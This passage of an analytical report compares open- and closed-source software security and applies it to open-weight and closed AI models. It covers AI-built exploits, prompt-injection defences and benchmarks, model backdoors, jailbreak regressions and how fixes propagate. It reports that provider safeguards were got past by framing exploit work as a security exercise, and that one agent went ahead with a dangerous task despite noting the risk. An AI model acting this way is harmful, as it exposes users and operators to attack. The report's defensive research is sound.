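This also changes how to read the older studies. Shi and colleagues concluded from records ending in 2020 that Firefox had become more secure over time, and it may have. But reported flaws can also decline partly because people have found most of what their current methods can find, and the rate jumps again when a better method arrives. An operator could be falsely reassured in the same way when a model, open or closed, stops failing last year's attack tests.

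Mozilla argued that the number of flaws in a program is finite and that defenders can now expect to find them all. Its own figures aren't yet enough to confirm this. The second search found about twelve times as many flaws as the first, whereas a shrinking supply would lead to fewer. But the second search also used a stronger model and may have covered more of the code. A fair test would run the same model with the same budget on the repaired code, and then repeat the search with a stronger model.

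Comparing two independent searches would also help to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one AI system finds 100 flaws, a second finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second system found 40% of the flaws on the first list, so it probably found about 40% of all the flaws, which puts the total near 200. Together the two have found 140, so defenders may be able to find the rest. If only four flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 2,000, and most have not been found. Both estimates are probably too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others and will tend to appear on both lists. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of Rescorla's p, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw.

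Cheap AI review helps open-source projects that never had enough volunteers, but it weakens the claim that only open code can have many reviewers. Microsoft can run thousands of AI reviewers on Windows source code without making it public. In the extension of Anderson's formula, such private review brings d, the advantage that openness gives defenders, closer to 1. Attackers can also use AI on public code, and projects that can't search for flaws first, or can't handle the resulting reports, may be worse off than before.

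### What carries over to weights

Readable code mainly helps people understand a flaw once they have a reason to look. The Heartbleed fix was a few lines that compared a message's claimed length with its real length. A programmer could read them and see that they blocked every false length, including ones nobody had tried. Someone who suspected xz could compare the release package with the public code and see what Jia Tan had added.

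Neither check works on an open-weight backend, because people can't read its weights, just as they couldn't read the xz test data. If the developer retrains the model to ignore Nate's note, comparing the new file with the old one won't reveal which other notes the model will now ignore. Operators can confirm that they received the file the developer published, which protects them from someone who alters it on the way but not from someone on the developer's staff who tampers with the model before release, as Jia Tan did with xz.

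A backdoor in a model would also be harder to notice than the one in xz. Freund noticed the xz backdoor because the added code took time to run. A model does the same calculations for each word whatever its weights contain, so a version trained to forward email when given a secret phrase could run as fast as a clean one.

Testing from the outside, which is how Codenomicon found Heartbleed, does carry over from open-source software to open-weight models. Customers can also test closed models this way, but published weights let other researchers repeat a test on exactly the same version, which makes a developer's security claims easier to check.

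The history of open-source software is a reason not to assume that people will test open-weight models just because they can. Most operators who download a model to sort their email will never test it. A few universities, security companies and government institutes are likely to do most of the testing, as a few skilled people did for OpenSSL, and they may concentrate on the most popular models. An operator who picks an obscure open-weight model may therefore benefit little from outside testing, even though attackers have full access to the weights.

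Even the slow decline seen in OpenBSD may not carry over to models. It depended on developers permanently removing each flaw, and nobody yet knows how to do that for prompt injection. Arena contestants also kept finding successful attacks.

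## How fast flaws are patched and exploited in open and closed software

Once someone finds a flaw, defenders try to write and install a fix before attackers can build an exploit. In the 2000s, open-source developers seem to have released fixes slightly faster than closed vendors, and attackers seem to have started attacking flaws slightly sooner in open-source software. Both differences were small compared with the weeks or months users took to install fixes. AI can now build some exploits within hours of a fix, even for Windows, whose source code is secret.

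### The stages of a flaw's life

Suppose the email assistant opens attachments with a PDF reader. A programmer introduces a flaw into the reader in 2022. A researcher discovers it in 2026 and reports it privately to the vendor on 1 March. On 1 April the vendor discloses the flaw and publishes a fix. An attacker studies the fix and has a working exploit by 1 May. The operator installs the fix on 16 May, so the attacker has had 15 days to use the exploit.

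If the vendor had written the fix nine days sooner, the later dates would probably have come nine days sooner too, and the attacker would still have had 15 days. A vendor's speed matters most when an attacker knows about the flaw before the fix comes out. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how quickly the operator installs the fix compared with how quickly the attacker exploits the flaw.

Openness made little clear difference at the first two stages. Flaws in large open-source projects lasted about four years on average before someone fixed them. Clark and colleagues found that the first flaw in a new release took about as long to turn up in open programs as in closed ones.

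### How quickly vendors release fixes

*Software Vulnerabilities* (Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees, 2005) measured how long operating-system vendors took to release a fix after learning of a flaw. The table shows the average number of days, with the number of flaws in brackets.

| Year | Open source | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 98.9 (10) | 34.7 (6) |
| 2001 | 29.4 (64) | 53.4 (33) |
| 2002 | 35.8 (67) | 43.9 (94) |
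| 2003 | 29.7 (75) | 41.0 (82) |
| 2004 | 17.8 (12) | 5.8 (9) |
| All years | 33.8 (228) | 42.4 (224) |

Open-source vendors patched flaws about nine days faster overall. They were faster in the three years with plenty of data and slower in the two years with hardly any. The overall difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which doesn't account for the possibility that closed vendors are faster. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

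Another 170 flaws had no recorded discovery date. When Sridhar and colleagues estimated the missing dates and added these flaws, the averages became 34.3 days for open source and 38.9 for closed (p = 0.10). They also left out flaws that affected both kinds of system, because they couldn't tell when each vendor had learned of them. Those flaws would have made the fairest comparison, since both kinds of vendor had to fix the same mistake.

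*Vulnerabilities and Patches of Open Source Software* (Altinkemer, Rees and Sridhar, 2008), a later version of the study, again described open-source vendors as only "marginally quicker". Hoepman and Jacobs relied on evidence of a much larger advantage, citing a finding that open-source patches took half as long.

Schryen's *A comprehensive and comparative analysis of the patching behavior* (2009) covered databases, browsers, email programs and office software as well as operating systems. He concluded that a vendor's own policy determined how it patched, and that open development made little difference. His larger comparison of 17 programs also found no significant difference between open and closed vendors.

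Vendors can change how often they release patches without changing whether their source code is public. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study, that Mozilla recently began releasing small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month. Firefox's code was already public when the updates were monthly. Microsoft still releases most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, but releases the most urgent ones as soon as they're ready. It could change that schedule without publishing any source code.

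### What publicity does to vendors

The agreed delay in coordinated disclosure often serves as a deadline, after which the flaw becomes public even if the vendor has no fix. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports from researchers to vendors, normally allows 45 days. The deadline is meant to stop vendors from ignoring reports, as one company did when it spent nine months arguing about Anderson's flaw.

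*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 2% chance of finishing a patch each day would take 50 days on average if the flaw stayed private, but 20 days if publication raised that chance to 5%. Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed ones, which fits the small difference in Sridhar and colleagues' data.

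Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long the flaws in Arora's data stayed unpatched, and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. But a simple plot can mislead, because researchers may be more careful to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and vendors may fix those first because of the danger. Private flaws would then get faster fixes even if publicity did speed vendors up. Arora and colleagues tried to separate these effects statistically, so their estimate is probably the better guide, though it comes from flaws reported in the early 2000s.

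Publicity also helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks start sooner when someone announces a flaw to everyone at once. Sridhar and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Arora, Telang and Xu, which concluded that society does best when a neutral intermediary handles disclosure. The intermediary can threaten to publish a flaw without having to do so immediately.

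### How soon attackers used open-source flaws

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied whether attackers exploit open-source flaws more than closed ones. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he used two years of records from SecureWorks, with 400 million alerts from 960 clients whose networks the company monitored for intrusions. He matched the alerts to flaws in a US government database and classified the affected software by hand as open or closed.

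Attempts to exploit open-source flaws began about three days sooner than attempts to exploit closed-source flaws, and they spread roughly 50% more widely among the clients. Many of these attempts may have failed.

In *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, Ransbotham explains that public code could improve security before release, because more people can look for flaws and remove them, but weaken it after release, because attackers can read the code to learn how to exploit any that remain. The security magazine Xakep (2010) reported that this was one of his reasons for not calling open-source software less secure overall.

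Suppose an open-source program is released with 60 flaws and a similar closed one with 100. If attackers exploit 15% of the open program's flaws and 10% of the closed program's, each open-source flaw is 50% more likely to be exploited, but the open program has nine exploited flaws and the closed one has ten. Ransbotham's records couldn't show whether real programs follow this pattern because they included only flaws found after release.

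Dave Aitel, who ran a company that sold hacking tools to security testers, thought a better analysis would probably reverse the result. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, Aitel (2010) pointed out that a single heavily attacked flaw in the blogging software WordPress could change the outcome. He also objected that the study ignored zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet, for which attackers may use a different mix of open and closed software flaws.

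His most interesting objection concerned Microsoft's monthly releases. If Microsoft fixes ten flaws on the same day, an attacker may need an exploit for only one, because any computer missing one fix is probably missing all ten. The other nine look as though nobody wanted to exploit them. An open-source project that fixes ten flaws on ten different days gives attackers a reason to build more exploits. So part of the difference Ransbotham found may come from release schedules, which again are a matter of vendor policy.

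The alerts could also be misleading. Intrusion detectors recognise many attacks by matching them to signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Ransbotham found that flaws with signatures attracted earlier and more widespread attacks, and suggested that attackers were studying the signatures to work out the flaws. Another possible explanation is that detectors miss attacks for which they have no signature. If public source code makes signatures easier to write, open-source flaws would look more heavily attacked than they were.

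Even if the three-day difference is real, it's small. If it takes 45 days for half of all users to install a fix, and they install it at a steady rate, fewer than 5% install it in any three-day period. Attackers who begin three days sooner therefore find only slightly more computers without the fix.

### How slowly users install fixes

The 45-day figure comes from *The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues. They studied five years of data from 8.4 million computers running Symantec's security software. The data covered 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, some open-source, such as Firefox, and others closed, such as Adobe Reader and Microsoft Word.

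For 77% of the flaws, vendors began delivering fixes within a week before or after disclosure. The typical fix took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, though it took only 18 days among security analysts and 24 among software developers. When an exploit became available, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the fix. All but one of the exploits that Symantec saw in real attacks appeared while more than half of the computers were still vulnerable.

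The updating system made a large difference. Only Chrome, which updated itself automatically in every version studied, got fixes onto 90% of vulnerable computers for more than 90% of its groups of flaws. Firefox's source code was also public, but many of its versions at the time still required users to act before installing an update.

Nappa and colleagues also found 80 flaws, each in code that two programs shared. The fixes for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and as much as 118 days apart. Attackers could use the first fix to learn how to attack the program that was still unpatched. Firefox and Thunderbird shared 69 of the 80 flaws, so the median mainly describes how Mozilla handled its own products.

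A user could also install every update for a program and still have a vulnerable copy of its code inside another program. For example, Adobe Reader came with its own copy of the code that plays Flash content. Someone who updated Flash in the browser but kept an old version of Reader could still be attacked through a PDF file. Copied open-source code causes the same problem, and it's worse when nobody recorded where the copy came from.

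An agent can easily contain several copies of the same code. The email assistant's harness, PDF reader and calendar plug-in might each include a different version of a library for opening images. Updating one copy leaves the others unchanged.

Businesses aren't necessarily better than home users at installing fixes. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) tracks the software that more than 150,000 medium and large American firms used to run their websites between 2000 and 2018. Nearly 76% of the firms left severe flaws unpatched for at least six months after a fix was available. One such delay during the whole period may be enough for a firm to be counted, so the share with a vulnerable server on any given day was probably lower.

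That server software was open source, and volunteers and a non-profit foundation supplied the updates. The firms could read the code, study the fix and install it, but most waited. Such delays can be expensive. In 2003, attacks on flaws more than six months old put Bank of America's cash machines out of service and forced Continental Airlines to cancel flights.

### AI and the race to exploit a fix

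For a long time, users who were slow to install fixes had some protection because turning a fix into an exploit took skill. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much of this work AI can do, using Anthropic's models with their safeguards switched off. They gave the models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages, and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models could read Firefox's source code, but for Windows they had only the finished program, the output of tools that try to turn it back into readable code, and other public information.

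The table shows how many flaws each model could trigger on demand, usually causing a crash, and how many it turned into working exploits.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox flaws triggered | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows flaws triggered | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

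Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. If an attacker had run it on the day Mozilla published the fix, an exploit would have been ready 18 days before users could get the patched version. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

Microsoft's risk ratings poorly predicted what Mythos Preview could do. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those, and it fully exploited one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category. An operator who delays patching flaws rated "unlikely" to be exploited may therefore be relying on ratings that Microsoft designed with human attackers in mind.

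These tests fall short of real break-ins. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections, and all the Windows flaws required an attacker who could already run programs on the computer. A real attacker also has to find victims, reach them and avoid detection. But AI has greatly sped up the step that used to need the rarest skills.

Ament and colleagues came closer to a real attack on Firefox. They tested the whole browser, and GLM 5.3 had to read a file from the computer of someone who had only visited a web page. It succeeded against six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each version came out. It had 48 hours for each exploit, and the fastest attempt took 12.

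The cost of about $1,000 per version excludes most of the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so the public fix alone wasn't enough to build them. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

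Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 trying to exploit Chrome with GLM 5.3, without success. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better model or better instructions might have worked. But most of Chrome's code is also public, so readable fixes alone don't make a browser easy to exploit.

No provider's safeguards stopped any of this, including those of Z.ai, the maker of GLM 5.3. Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise, and an attacker could do the same. An attacker who downloaded the model wouldn't have to get past a provider.

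### PHP2Shell

Attackers may not even have to wait for a fix to find a flaw. PHP is an open-source programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, later known as PHP2Shell. Security researchers had reported the flaws after checking PHP with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

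Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites could patch them. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* recounts. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported that nobody had yet seen mass exploitation.

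So at least some attackers had a working exploit within five days of the fix, but the feared wave of attacks hadn't arrived by then. It's hard to say why, but the leak warned defenders as well as attackers, and some large sites reacted within hours or days instead of the usual weeks. Operators can't count on that much publicity for an ordinary flaw in a PDF reader.

A single person can leak the existence of a flaw in closed software too. But once people hear that an open-source program has a flaw, anyone can use an AI model to search the code for it. With closed software, they would have to work from the compiled program, which is a much smaller obstacle than it used to be.

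### Where hidden source still helps

Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows ones. The two tests were too different for a precise comparison, but the model could exploit Windows flaws even though the source code is secret. That secrecy may have hindered the weaker Opus 4.8, which exploited two Firefox flaws and none in Windows, although the Windows task could have been harder for other reasons.

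Microsoft also publishes the names of many functions inside Windows, which makes things somewhat easier, and the model had these names in the test. A vendor that publishes less might gain more time.

For software that people install, a closed vendor's main advantage may now be its control over when fixes become public. Attackers can't examine a Windows fix until Microsoft releases it, and users can start installing it at the same time. Mozilla puts Firefox fixes in its public code before users can install them. For the fixes in Anthropic's test, the median delay was 19 days.

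An open-source project can get much of this advantage by keeping security fixes private until release day, as Ament and colleagues recommend. But then outsiders can't check the fixes before release and catch mistakes that could leave flaws in place. Releasing more often shortens the wait between writing a fix and releasing it without this drawback, and both Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week.

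Ament and colleagues also advise against fixing several flaws in one release if attackers could combine them. That complicates Aitel's point about Microsoft's monthly releases. Attackers used to need only one exploit from a bundle and ignored the other flaws, but now they can have an AI model study the whole bundle for little money.

In the extension of Anderson's formula, all this brings *a*, the factor by which openness speeds up attackers, closer to 1 for flaws with a released fix. The evidence is weaker for unreported flaws, because neither test measured how much source code helps a model find them.

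### What a slow update costs now

An attacker has a working exploit to use for roughly the time the operator takes to patch minus the time the attacker takes to build the exploit. The table shows this window for three operators, counting both times from the day the fix comes out. Taking 30 days to build an exploit is typical of the Mandiant analysis, and taking one day is typical of what AI did in 2026.

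| Operator installs the fix after | Days exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if the exploit takes 1 day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| 45 days | 15 | 44 |

An operator who took two weeks to test and install each fix used to be safe from most exploits built this way, but that delay now leaves the email assistant exposed for almost the whole two weeks. The slowest operator is now exposed for nearly three times as many days as before.

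Even a well-run update system can be too slow. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Installing every update immediately is also risky, because an operator who skips testing will sometimes install a bad update that breaks the assistant.

An open-weight model needs software to load it and answer the agent's requests, and that software has flaws like any other. An operator that runs the model on its own machines has to patch this software itself, along with the harness and everything the agent uses. A closed model's provider patches the serving software for all its customers, and so does a company that rents out an open-weight model. Given how long most of those American firms left their web servers unpatched, many operators would probably be safer letting someone else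 run the model, whether or not its weights are public.

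## Whether a fix can reach a published model

A developer can publish safer weights in a day, but the old weights stay on every machine that has a copy until someone replaces them. The developer of a closed model can get a fix to customers faster, especially if the fix is a filter. That advantage shrinks when the fix is a newly trained model, because many customers tie their software to one version and keep using it until the developer shuts it down. Fixes to either kind of backend are partial, and a new version is sometimes easier to hijack than the one it replaces.

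### What can stand in for a patch

Suppose researchers discover that notes like Nate's fool the email assistant. They can't correct a faulty line, as they could in its PDF reader, because no line in a weights file makes the model obey Nate. The developer and the operator have four substitutes:

- Retraining on known attacks. The developer collects emails that worked, pairs each with the reply the model should have given, and trains the model further until those replies become more likely.
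- A new checkpoint, meaning a new saved set of weights. Developers often add the attack data to the training of their next model, which changes much else about it as well.
- A changed system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions. The operator might add a warning never to act on requests inside an email.
- An added filter, which checks emails before the model reads them or tool calls before the software runs them.

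Retraining changes how likely an attack is to work. If it cuts the chance that a given kind of malicious email works from 5% to 1%, an attacker who sends 100 of them still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The operator can change the system prompt the same day, whether the backend is open-weight or closed. *INFUSE* measured how much this helps on five models, using 20 attacks and tasks on which agents were especially easy to hijack. Without a defence, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. Explicit warnings against injected instructions cut that to 14.3%, and labels around each piece of outside material cut it to about 26%. Rewording the material before the model read it helped less on average and made two of the five models slightly easier to hijack.

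The warnings also changed how many of their users' tasks the models completed. The completion rate rose by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 17 points for Gemma 3 12B. An operator who copies a warning that worked well for someone else may therefore get a less useful assistant.

Prompt changes did less against subtler attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The best prompt change for each of two open-weight models cut the attacks' success rate from 23.2% to 16.6% on DeepSeek V3.1 and from 17.4% to 7.8% on Kimi K2.5. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it, made almost no difference on either model.

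Filters depend heavily on what their makers trained them to catch. In *INFUSE*'s tests, two ready-made filters, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, left the attack success rate at about 44%. Both come from a line of filters designed for harmful chat messages, which look quite different from an instruction hidden in a configuration file. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did far better, but that was against the one technique Anthropic built it to stop.

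### Whether newer versions are harder to hijack

If developers keep learning from attacks, each version of a model should resist them better than the last. That has happened in several model families, but not reliably.

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks that each contained a trap. Some traps were in the user's request and others in material the agent would come across, such as a README file or command output. Every task had a harmless twin. A task counted towards a model's score only if the agent completed the twin in all four runs, so a model could not look safe merely by being incapable. The task counted as compromised if the agent did harm in any of four runs with the trap.

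The table combines three of their comparisons with one from *INFUSE*, which tested only attacks hidden in outside material.

| Older and newer version | Weights | Test | Older | Newer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | Open | Feng and colleagues, in Claude Code | 88.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | Closed | Feng and colleagues, in Claude Code | 52.8% | 20.9% |
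| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Feng and colleagues, in Codex | 70.4% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | *INFUSE* | 17.6% | 41.9% |

Both Qwen models have 27 billion parameters, so an operator could switch to the newer one on much the same hardware and roughly halve the rate. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the researchers adjusted the tasks to trap Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the older generation, and Qwen3.5-27B may share its weaknesses. Some of the researchers also work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

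Claude improved most against traps in outside material, the kind that matters most to the email assistant. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the success rate of these traps fell by 40 percentage points, compared with 21 points for traps in the user's own request. GPT-5.6 Sol remained much worse at resisting traps in outside material than those in direct requests.

The newer Gemini model was hijacked at more than twice the rate of the older one. It also completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 67.5% for the older model, so it may have been better at carrying out an attacker's instructions too. The two models had different numbers of runs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

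Google's open-weight Gemma family had a similar setback with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to develop attacks against each of four generations. From oldest to newest, the success rates were 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%. Gemma 3, the worst, was the first of the four that could read images, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disturbed earlier safety training. With only three searches per model, the differences could not reach statistical significance, but every search against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

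Similarly, *Robustness Over Time* (2023) found that updates to OpenAI's GPT models did not consistently make them better at handling text altered to mislead them.

Developers can also mistake a change in a model for a repair. When Mitra replayed attacks word for word on other model generations, between 1.4% and 7.9% worked. The attacks were specific to one model, rather than blocked by repairs, because newer attacks also failed on older models that nobody had repaired against them. *REPRO* (2026) reports that jailbreaks found on Grok 2 often worked on Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 after small changes, though it did not measure how often. A new checkpoint that resists last year's saved attack emails may therefore still be vulnerable to lightly reworded versions.

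The software around a model, called a harness, can also undo an improvement, so a developer who has fixed the weights can't ensure that every harness preserves the fix. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the open-weight GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks in a minimal harness and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. They didn't isolate the cause, but they noticed that Codex's standing instructions include "keep going until the query is completely resolved". In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to make customers' support files downloadable without a login. Kimi K3 identified the danger in its written reasoning and considered pausing, then cited the instruction to work autonomously and went ahead. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped.

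### How a fix reaches a closed model's customers

The developer of a closed model can put a new filter in front of every version it serves, so the filter reaches even customers who never update their software. A retrained model spreads more slowly, because the customer's software asks for a model by name. That name may be an alias, which leads to whichever version the developer currently recommends, or a snapshot, which always leads to the same version. The email assistant can get the retrained model overnight if it uses an alias, but if its operator has pinned a snapshot, it keeps the old model until someone edits the name.

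*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times.

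Pinned snapshots can stay in service for years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest date on which it might shut down a generally available Gemini model. OpenAI and Google can shut down preview versions with two weeks' notice.

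Many customers don't switch models until after theirs is shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes that moved software off these three companies' retired models. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. The typical change came 158 days after the announcement and 39 days after the shutdown. In 94% of cases, programmers had to edit source code because the model's name was written into the program rather than kept in a settings file.

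Longer notice seems to help. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes came late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's. But moving off the Assistants API required rewriting software, which may have made people plan ahead.

GitHub contains many programs that hardly anyone uses, and only 40% of the late changes that Kim examined repaired something in production. Still, customers have a stronger reason to act on a shutdown than on a security notice, because ignoring a shutdown breaks their software. They may well be slower to leave an old version that still works but is easier to hijack.

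After a shutdown, attackers can at least no longer hijack an assistant still tied to the old model, because the assistant stops answering.

### How a fix reaches copies of open weights

A fix to an open-weight model depends on more people than a fix to a closed one. The developer publishes a new file. Each hosting company decides whether to offer it and whether to keep the old one. Each operator running its own copy has to hear about the new version, download it, test it and switch. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat that training on the new ones, which can take a lot of work. Kim found that programs built on a fine-tuned model typically needed almost 700 new lines of code when the underlying model became unavailable, while programs that only prompted the model needed six.

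No complete record exists of which open-weight versions people run. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests sent in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that compares hosts and routes traffic between them. DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models still received 32% of the requests in the paper's published ranking, more than any other entry. Many customers did move quickly, since the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 already had about 25%. Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after Alibaba had released Qwen3.

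People may have good reasons for staying on their current version, such as prompts they have tuned and tests they have already run. Li and colleagues caution that data from a single period can't show how long customers take to switch. The customers they studied also rented models from hosts, where changing version can be as simple as changing a name, while people who run their own copies have more to do.

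*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about people who run open-weight models on their own machines, using a popular program called Ollama. The researchers scanned the internet every day for a year for Ollama servers that anyone could reach, and found 152,137 addresses. For each of five known flaws in the program, they checked how many of the addresses running a version without the fix ever upgraded. The share ranged from 0.43% to 2.90%, depending on the flaw. The servers as a group became safer mainly because old ones disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software.

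That figure understates how many operators upgraded, because an operator who updated and then got a new internet address would look like one server leaving and another arriving. People who leave a model server open to the internet are also probably more careless than average, and the study tracked updates to the program that runs the model, not to the weights. Still, the study gives little reason to expect such operators to replace a working model because its developer has published a more resistant one.

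It is even harder to get a fix to models derived from the original. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced one model on Hugging Face whose file could run hostile code when a program loaded it. Other people had used the model in 82 online demos and fine-tuned it into 24 other models. The original's security warning appeared only on its own page. Most of the variants had not been scanned, but several of those that had been triggered similar warnings.

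A developer who wanted to warn everyone using its open-weight model or a derivative about a flaw would struggle to identify them all. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that people who upload a derivative to a model-sharing site can choose whether to name the model it came from, and nobody checks the answer. Companies may also not know which models they are running. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

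Hosting companies could do much of this work. A host that replaces an old version updates all its customers at once, as the developer of a closed model would. But hosts also alter the models they serve, for example by compressing the weights to save memory. Abraham and Bucknall found that the main gap in hosts' documentation was incomplete information about such changes. An operator who rents the same model from a different host should therefore test it again.

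### What a late fix costs

In a hypothetical case, an email assistant receives 100 hostile emails a day, and 5% of them succeed. A fix that cuts the success rate to 1% would reduce successful attacks from five a day to one, so each day of delay in applying it allows four more.

| Fix arrives | Successes before the fix | Successes after the fix | Total over 365 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 30 | 150 | 335 | 485 |
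| Day 180 | 900 | 185 | 1,085 |
| Never | 1,825 | 0 | 1,825 |

Each day of delay allows four more successful attacks. An operator who installs new open weights on day 30 suffers as many as a closed model's customer who gets the fix that day, so the average depends on how many operators install the new weights.

Suppose the developers of a closed model and an open model write equally good fixes on the same day. If 90% of the closed model's customers get the fix on day 30 and the other 10%, who have pinned an old version, get it on day 180, the customers average 545 successful attacks each. If 30% of the open model's operators install the fix on day 30, 30% install it on day 180 and 40% never do, the operators average about 1,200 each, more than twice as many.

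Attackers also adapt. If they find new wordings that raise the success rate from 1% back to 3% a hundred days after the day-30 fix, the year's total is 955, nearly as bad as waiting until day 180 for a lasting fix. A developer who delivers one fix quickly but then stops looking for new attacks loses most of the benefit.

### The case for a model that never changes

All of this assumes that updates make a model more secure, but the Gemini and Gemma results show that they may not. An operator with its own copy of the model's weights can avoid a bad update by keeping the version it has. Suppose a model receives the same 100 hostile emails a day and attackers fool it 1% of the time. Without an update, they succeed 365 times in a year. If an unannounced update raises the rate to 8% for 60 days before anyone notices, they succeed 785 times.

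Abraham and Bucknall call a change like that a silent update, meaning one that affects what users experience without any public notice tied to a version and date. It needn't involve the weights. A provider can alter a filter, its own hidden instructions or the rule that decides which model answers a request, and pinning a snapshot doesn't protect customers from any of these. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one in its safety documents. (The study examined what companies disclosed, so it can't say how often they made silent changes.)

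An operator who keeps the file can also rerun a test on exactly the same weights. It can save the emails that fooled the assistant, change one instruction, and run them again, so that any difference comes from the instruction or from chance. It can run old and new checkpoints side by side for a month, and go back to the old one years later if the new one performs worse. Researchers who rely on closed models sometimes can't finish a study. *INFUSE* has no results for how well Claude 3 Haiku does its ordinary tasks, because Anthropic retired the model before the researchers had run that part.

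Only operators who test get these advantages. For everyone else, a frozen model mostly means that nobody is responding as attackers learn its weaknesses. A careful operator can protect a frozen model by changing the prompt and filters around it, and in *INFUSE* a better prompt helped more than many version changes did. The operator can also adopt new weights on its own schedule, after checking that they are better.

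Closed developers could offer most of this too, by announcing every change and keeping old snapshots available for longer. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose a change or test again when a system gains new capabilities, when its behaviour drifts measurably, or when they replace a component such as a filter. However, if old snapshots stayed available for longer, customers could also keep using a weak version for longer.

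### Who reports a weakness, and who hears about it

Coordinated disclosure assumes that whoever finds a flaw can report it to someone able to fix it for everybody. A closed model's developer can do that. The developer of an open-weight model can produce a better version but can't install it on other people's systems, so hosts, operators and makers of derivatives need the report too. A private report is more likely to leak when more people receive it.

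A useful report also needs more detail than one for ordinary software. An attack that works once may fail on a second try, as some did in the prompt injection arena, so the developer can't learn much from a single transcript of a hijacked assistant. The developer would need the exact version, the harness and settings, how many attempts were made and how many worked, and ideally some reworded variants to show whether the attack works only with that email or also with similar ones.

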